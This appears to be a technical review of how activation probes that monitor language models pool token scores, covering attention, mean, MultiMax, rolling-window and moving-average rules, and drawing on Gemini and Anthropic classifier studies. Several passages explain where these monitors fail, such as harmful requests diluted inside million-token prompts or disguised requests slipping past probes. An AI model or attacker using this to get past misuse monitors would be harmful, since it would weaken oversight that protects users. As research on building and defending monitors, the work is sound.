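On Anthropic HH, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755, while McKenzie and colleagues reached about 0.95 with the same kind of training data. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the size of the language model explains the gap. But they also quote McKenzie and colleagues' averages over the outside test sets, which are 0.887 with an 8B model, 0.913 with a 27B model and 0.916 with the 70B model. In a short project from January 2026, Wiryadi obtained an average of 0.905 with Llama 3.1 8B. Size is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 0.2, because the 8B averages are only 0.01 to 0.03 below the 70B average, although averages over several test sets could hide an unusually large effect on Anthropic HH.

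The choice of layer is another possible explanation. Wiryadi read layer 12 of 32, which is proportionally about as deep as McKenzie and colleagues' layer 31 of 80. Bajwa and Poesio read layer 20 because a probe on that layer did best in cross-validation on the synthetic texts. Choosing a layer this way can cause the same problem as choosing an aggregation rule this way. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training texts, stored the language model's weights at reduced precision, and removed the chat markers before pooling.

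The choice of layer also affects the comparison between rules. Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer using a mean-pooled difference of means, and McKenzie and colleagues chose theirs using an early probe design, apparently also a mean probe. Both choices favour the mean over the last token, though the last token still did better on sycophancy.

### Why the last token fails on high-stakes texts

McKenzie and colleagues think softmax, attention and the mean do best because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all its tokens, and only these three rules use them all. Bajwa and Poesio adopt the same explanation for their high-stakes results.

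The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole conversation. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic last-token probe scored 0.968 on held-out synthetic texts, so for short single messages that state holds most of the information the probe needs. The score fell to 0.686 only when the conversations changed.

How far a probe falls also depends on how its direction was fitted:

| Probe | Same kind | Anthropic HH | Loss |
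|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, last | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.282 |
| Logistic, mean | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.219 |
| Difference, last | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.198 |
| Difference, mean | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.225 |

With logistic regression, last-token probes lose more performance on new conversations than mean-pooled probes do, but with the difference of means they lose slightly less. Overfitting to the final tokens of the training texts explains this difference better than a lack of information at the last position, which should hurt both kinds of last-token probe. The training texts are single user messages, while the Anthropic HH conversations that Bajwa and Poesio show end with a chatbot's reply.

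McKenzie and colleagues' own examples also fit poorly with the idea that every token matters. In a request about laundering money, the probe's scores and weights peaked at "money" and "launder". In another test, a user asked whether it was wrong to carry a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The attention probe classified this as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". They also found that adding a harmless request to a harmful one can lower the score while contributing no evidence, as when a user asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

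*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives the clearest evidence against using the last token as a summary of the response. It compares probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty from the mean over the response, the last response token, or a random response token. On texts like the training data, the last token did about as well as the mean. On texts less like the training data, the mean was the most robust, and the last token did no better than the random one, although a good summary should beat a token that may come before most of the response. The finding held across several language models.

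Averaging may then help simply because it reduces noise, whether or not the property depends on the whole text.

Three experiments would separate the possibilities:

1. Show GPT-4o only the most alarming 40-token passage of each conversation and compare its labels with those for the full text. If they mostly agree, the stakes don't depend on the whole conversation. This needs no probe.
2. Train the last-token and mean probes on labelled conversations from the target collection. If the last token catches up, its state held the information and only the direction failed to transfer. If it stays behind, the information is missing or a linear probe cannot read it. McKenzie and colleagues had 1,028 development conversations from Anthropic HH, but report this kind of retraining only for attention and softmax.
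3. Add the same closing sentence to every training and test text and read its final token. If the gap to the mean shrinks without any target labels, the changing final token was a large part of the problem.

If a last-token probe transfers poorly to new text, its builder can collect a few hundred texts of the target kind or make all texts end the same way. Neither remedy helps if the evidence never reaches the last position.

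### Which results depend on the concept

For high-stakes conversations, both studies find that pooling by mean or attention beats reading the last token on data unlike the training data. This holds in language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and with two ways of fitting a direction. The studies are not fully independent, because they share their training data and Anthropic HH. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* finds the same pattern for probes of uncertainty. The results for sycophancy contradict this pattern, and those for deception are mixed. On Roleplaying, the mean is far ahead with logistic regression, but with the difference of means the last token leads by 0.015, well within the statistical uncertainty.

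Neither study supports a general preference between attention pooling and mean pooling. Attention pooling did slightly better in the 70B model, while in the 8B model, which did better depended on the test set. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, attention pooling trailed mean pooling by a large margin even when the probe stayed on the same language model, so its poor results there do not count as a failure to transfer between models.

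The success of the maximum on MTS Dialog has the weakest support of these findings, because it comes from just 86 conversations and Bajwa and Poesio did not test the maximum.

Both studies show that high scores on texts like the training data predict scores on other texts poorly. It is safer to choose the rule on a collection that differs from the training texts in both format and subject, and keep other collections for the final test. McKenzie and colleagues came close to this design, because two of their six collections were absent from the development data.

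## Long inputs and monitors built for deployment

In the outside datasets that McKenzie and colleagues used, the average text length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens. Users of a deployed chatbot can submit far more, such as a whole code base with a question about it. Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes trained on short texts work on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The mean and attention probes missed most of the attacks in these prompts, while probes based on a local peak caught nearly all of them.

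### The Gemini experiment

The probes read a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

The researchers built long harmless prompts by adding code from related public repositories before or after ordinary coding requests. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

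Training used no long prompts. Each probe's threshold was chosen using only short texts, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as misses.

Kramár and colleagues trained on short texts mainly to limit cost. If Gemini's hidden states were the size of Llama-3.3-70B's, those for a million-token prompt would fill about 16 gigabytes at one layer, at two bytes per number. A training set of such prompts does not fit into an accelerator's memory. When they trained an attention probe on long prompts, moving the data in and out of memory made training 22 times as expensive.

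### Two rules that look for a local peak

Like the ten-head attention probe described earlier, the two new designs first use a small network to turn each hidden state hⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. They differ in the steps that follow.

MultiMax works in three steps:

1. Each head r has its own value vector vᵣ and scores every token with it.
2. Each head keeps its highest score, from whichever token that comes.
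3. The probe adds up the heads' highest scores.

In one formula:

s = Σᵣ maxⱼ (vᵣ·yⱼ)

MultiMax does not average over tokens, so harmless tokens cannot dilute a high score. But its heads can take their maxima from different tokens. It is therefore a coordinate-wise maximum over a few learned coordinates, all with the same positive weight, and its score can exceed that of every single token. Suppose a probe has two heads, and a harmless token in one file scores 3 and 0 while another in a different file scores 0 and 3. Each token's scores add up to 3, but MultiMax returns 6.

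Rolling-window attention keeps the attention weights but applies them only within short windows:

1. Each token gets a query score q·yⱼ and a value score v·yⱼ, as in ordinary attention.
2. For every run of ten neighbouring tokens, the probe computes an attention-weighted average of the value scores.
3. The probe returns the highest of these averages.

For the window that ends at token t, the average is

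v̄ₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where both sums run over the ten tokens from t − 9 to t. The formula covers one head, and the paper leaves open whether the ten heads choose their windows separately or together.

Each window divides its weight among only ten tokens, however long the text is. A token whose query score is 8 above the others gets a weight of 0.997 in its window, compared with 0.003 in an ordinary softmax over 900,000 tokens. The window also reduces the effect of stray peaks. A token with a high value score but an ordinary query score gets only about a tenth of the weight in its window, whereas MultiMax counts its value score in full.

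### Which way the errors moved

The table compares error rates on short and long prompts at the same threshold. It includes the moving-average probe from the first section.

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
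| Rolling-window attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The false-alarm rates for short and long prompts can be compared fairly directly, because the harmless requests in both come from the same test collection and the main difference is the code added to the long prompts. The short and long attacks use different requests, so small changes in the miss rate are less informative.

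The errors changed as the theory of thresholds predicts. With mean and attention pooling, false alarms became rarer and misses far more common, while MultiMax and the moving average showed the opposite pattern. Rolling-window attention changed least, and its small rise in false alarms could be due to chance.

MultiMax's false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones, less than the formula for independent tokens would suggest. The formula would give that rise if a long prompt had about 27 independent chances of causing an error for each one in a short prompt. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, the long ones would have 900 chances, and the formula would predict false alarms on 93% of long prompts. The effective number of chances is smaller because tokens of code resemble one another.

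Adding heads made MultiMax much worse. With 20 heads, it flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts but only 1.1% of the short ones. This is plausible if the heads' maxima come from unrelated places in the prompt, since each extra head adds another maximum to the sum. But the result comes from one selected training run, and MultiMax probes vary a lot between runs.

Although MultiMax missed fewer long attacks than rolling-window attention did, an appendix suggests that rolling-window attention offers a better trade-off between misses and false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses less weight in choosing the threshold, MultiMax missed 3.9% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 3.3% of the long harmless prompts. Both rates are higher than those of rolling-window attention in the table.

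For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini models directly whether each prompt was an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%, so long prompts are hard even for some classifiers that read the text itself.

### Did the attention weights disperse?

Attention produced no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts but missed almost nine in ten attacks, which contradicts the paper's claim that its softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts". The same pattern appears with the alternative threshold. The paper's other explanation, that MultiMax prevents dilution of the signal, fits the results much better.

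Kramár and colleagues do not report the attention weights, so their experiment does not show directly that the weights dispersed. The most informative evidence comes from probes trained with attention and then read with the per-head maximum. Misses on long attacks fell from 87.9% to zero, while false alarms rose from zero to 44.0%. Flagging 44% of prompts at random would still miss more than half of the attacks, so the value vectors must have responded to the harmful requests. The averaging step therefore lost evidence that the hidden states still contained.

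Averaging could have missed the long attacks in two ways. Harmless code may have received so much weight that long attacks no longer scored above long harmless prompts. Or the attacks may still have ranked higher, but with scores below a threshold set on short texts. The second problem would be much easier to fix. A monitor can always measure a prompt's length, so it could use a lower threshold for long prompts, and zero false alarms in 812 prompts leave some room to lower it. This would require a few long prompts for calibration but no training on them.

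An AUROC computed on the long prompts alone would distinguish the two possibilities, but the paper gives only error rates. One could measure dispersion directly by summing the weight on the tokens of a harmful request, first with the request alone and then with the surrounding code included.

The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of attacks, so attention can handle long inputs if training includes them. The probe also kept its accuracy on short prompts. This suggests that its attention weights became sharper, since a shift of all scores would have hurt accuracy on short prompts. There are no published weights to confirm this.

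### How far the results carry

Peak-seeking rules suit a short request inserted into harmless code because all the relevant evidence is in one compact passage. A mean could do better on an attack whose only evidence was weak hints spread across thousands of tokens. The paper does not separate the results by the request's position, and it tests no lengths between short requests and near-maximal prompts, so readers cannot tell whether attention begins to fail at 20,000 tokens or at 500,000.

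The number of long attacks was also small. The researchers started with 2,147 and removed 1,711 whose requests also appeared in the training data. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 prompts. MultiMax's 0.4% would then be one miss, and rolling-window attention's 3.0% would be seven, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. The rates for the probe trained on long prompts do not fit a test set of that size, so that probe apparently had a somewhat different test set.

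The study covers only one kind of misuse. The advantage of the new pooling rules also depends on input length. On the short public datasets described earlier, ordinary attention scored slightly higher than both MultiMax and the rolling window.

The overall ranking of probes depends heavily on how each kind of error is weighted. In the paper's combined test error, attention (3.5%) beats MultiMax (5.4%) even though attention misses 88% of the long attacks, because the long harmless prompts carry 44% of the weight in the published totals and the long attacks carry less than 2%. These shares follow from a weight of 2 for each attack set, which reproduces the published totals, but the paper states a weight of 5. With a weight of 5, MultiMax would come out slightly ahead, at 7.0% against 7.3%. Rolling-window attention beats both under either weighting.

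### Random seeds against probe design

Each probe starts training from random values, and the seed that determines them can change the result. Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The table gives the combined test error for the median seed, for the seed they kept and for the seed that happened to do best on the test data:

| Probe | Median seed | Seed kept | Best seed on test data |
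|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the median design. Replacing the linear mean probe with rolling-window attention reduced it by 3.7 points. The researchers conclude that improving the design is a better use of effort than trying more seeds, though they still recommend trying several seeds.

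The last column complicates this advice. The best attention seed had an error of 1.8%, lower than that of any rolling-window seed. Missing 88% of the long attacks, as the selected attention probe did, would alone add 1.5 points to the error, and that probe's other errors add another 2.0. The best seed therefore almost certainly missed far fewer long attacks, although it had the same design and short training texts.

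Picking the best of 100 seeds on the test data makes every design look better than it is, so a probe in use could not be expected to match the 1.8% result. But the validation data contained no long prompts, so it could not be used to tell which attention probes would handle them well. A small validation set of long prompts might have identified a good probe with far fewer resources than training on long prompts. In theory, two queries of different sharpness can work equally well on short texts while only the sharper one keeps attention concentrated in a long text, which may explain why seeds differ.

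The paper's significance tests also address variation between seeds. Rolling-window attention beat ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of simulated repetitions of the seed selection. The test prompts were the same in every repetition, so this figure does not account for the uncertainty from having only 231 long attacks.

The same method showed no clear winner among the best designs. Rolling-window attention beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve in 51% of repetitions. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, evaluated about 2,500 designs and arrived at a per-head maximum on its own. The final probe keeps both the highest and the lowest value of each learned coordinate, so strong evidence in either direction can affect the score. It missed 4.8% of the long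 attacks, with 1.7% false alarms. The probe was trained only on short texts, but AlphaEvolve used some long prompts to choose its design.

### Anthropic's moving average

Researchers at Anthropic had met the same problem a year earlier. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They observed that mean probes do worse on long inputs, which they put down to dilution. Their remedy was the moving-average probe, which keeps the mean probe's training and changes only the reading:

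pⱼ = σ(w·hⱼ), mⱼ = ½pⱼ + ½mⱼ₋₁, s = maxⱼ mⱼ

The sigmoid σ keeps each token's score between 0 and 1, and the running average m starts at zero.

The latest token has half the weight in the average, and the latest three together have 87.5%. The rule is therefore closer to a maximum over single tokens than to a rolling mean over 10 or 40 tokens, which is consistent with its many false alarms on long prompts in the Gemini study.

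That study tested a slightly different rule, however. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, without the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, one extreme token can close at most half of the gap between the running average and 1, so it takes several high-scoring tokens in a row to bring the average near 1. Without it, one sufficiently extreme token can push the average over any threshold. Some of the 13.5% false alarms may come from leaving out the sigmoid.

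In Anthropic's own tests, the moving-average probe did much better than the mean probe. Cunningham and colleagues measured how many attacks each classifier caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The moving-average probe ranked between two separate language-model classifiers that use roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which uses 0.6% as much. Both probes are trained in the same way, so the reading rule explains the gap.

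A third probe used the last token. The researchers appended a question about whether the input contained harmful biological information and read the final hidden state. This probe worked about as well as the moving average, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a suitable prompt makes the last token more informative. It takes more compute because the main model has to process the added question. The people who wrote the attacks in the test set were targeting other classifiers, so the comparison does not show how well any of these probes would resist attacks aimed at it.

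### Training a probe that can stop a response at any token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later Anthropic system whose probe checks a conversation continuously while Claude writes its answer. The probe smooths its scores, but a single score above the threshold raises an alarm, so the result for the whole conversation depends on the highest smoothed score.

The training labels apply to whole conversations and do not show where the harmful part begins. Training deals with this in three steps:

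1. Average the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ⱼ at each position.
2. Compute the training error at each position, using the label of the whole conversation.
3. Weight these errors by a softmax over the smoothed scores, so that positions with high scores count most.

An exponential moving average replaces the sliding window in deployment because it requires storing only one number. The researchers did not try the moving average in training.

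The third step matters because two conversations can share a harmless opening and differ only later. If every position counted equally, training on the harmful conversation would raise the opening's scores and training on the harmless one would lower them, leaving the probe uncertain about harmless text. With a softmax temperature of 1, as in the paper, if the opening has 100 positions with a score of −4 and is followed by ten harmful positions with a score of 4, the harmful positions receive 99.7% of the weight. The probe is then penalized very little for scoring the opening as harmless.

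The same weights help training reduce false alarms. In a harmless conversation of 110 positions, a single position with a score of 4 among others at −4 receives 96% of the weight. Training therefore focuses on lowering that score, which is the one that would trigger a false alarm in use.

Softmax dispersion limits this scheme too. If the opening had 20,000 positions instead of 100, the ten harmful positions in the example would receive 60% of the weight. With a million positions in the opening, they would receive 3%. The paper's test conversations were cut at 20,000 tokens, so its results do not cover prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

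The researchers tested each component on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Smoothing and softmax weighting each helped alone and worked best together. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or much longer ones. Training directly on the running maximum also did worse, which the paper links to the maximum's weak training signal.

### What happens after an alarm

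How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an alarm from the probe sends the conversation to a larger classifier instead of blocking the answer, and the final decision uses a weighted sum of both scores. Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the system adds roughly 1% more computation for Claude Opus 4.

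Such a system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, but an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier. This favours rules whose errors shift towards false alarms as texts get longer, such as a maximum or a short moving average. The mean and ordinary attention are riskier because their errors shift towards misses. The system can tolerate only so many false alarms, though, because running the second classifier on a large share of million-token prompts would take a lot of compute.

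Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with two thresholds. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. They report that their findings informed the probes now running on Gemini, but they don't say which aggregation rule those probes use. Neither company has published a comparison of aggregation rules on live traffic.

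A probe that handles long inputs well can still be fooled. In the Gemini study, every probe missed some deliberately disguised requests, and the rules that did best on them were not always those that did best on long prompts. Part of that difference again comes from thresholds, because a probe that flags more inputs overall also catches more of these attacks.

### Later comparisons

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling rules on a different task, detecting false statements in long answers written by a language model. It contrasts its max pooling with methods that combine token scores, so the maximum appears to be coordinate-wise. Max pooling had the highest average AUROC on all three models tested, both with answers of up to 256 tokens and with answers of up to 1,024. On Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points with the shorter answers to 12.1 with the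 longer ones.

That growth fits dilution, and a badly placed threshold cannot explain a difference in AUROC. But the maximum's own score also rose with longer answers on all three models, so the task did not get harder for it. Part of that rise could come from length itself, which can inflate a maximum's AUROC if longer answers also contain more errors. On the largest model (70 billion parameters), a method that combines token scores came within half a point of the maximum at the longer limit. Even the longest of these answers are only about a thousandth as long as the Gemini prompts.

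Other researchers now use the deployed designs as baselines, though not always in their original form. *Speculative Probing* (2026) calls MultiMax a production-style probe, while Kramár and colleagues selected rolling-window attention for further experiments. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes mean, softmax, attention, rolling-window attention and Anthropic's smoothed probe among its baselines. It says the smoothed probe combines window scores with a softmax, but Anthropic's probe uses the softmax only in training. A low score for the softmax version would therefore not show that Anthropic's probe performs poorly.
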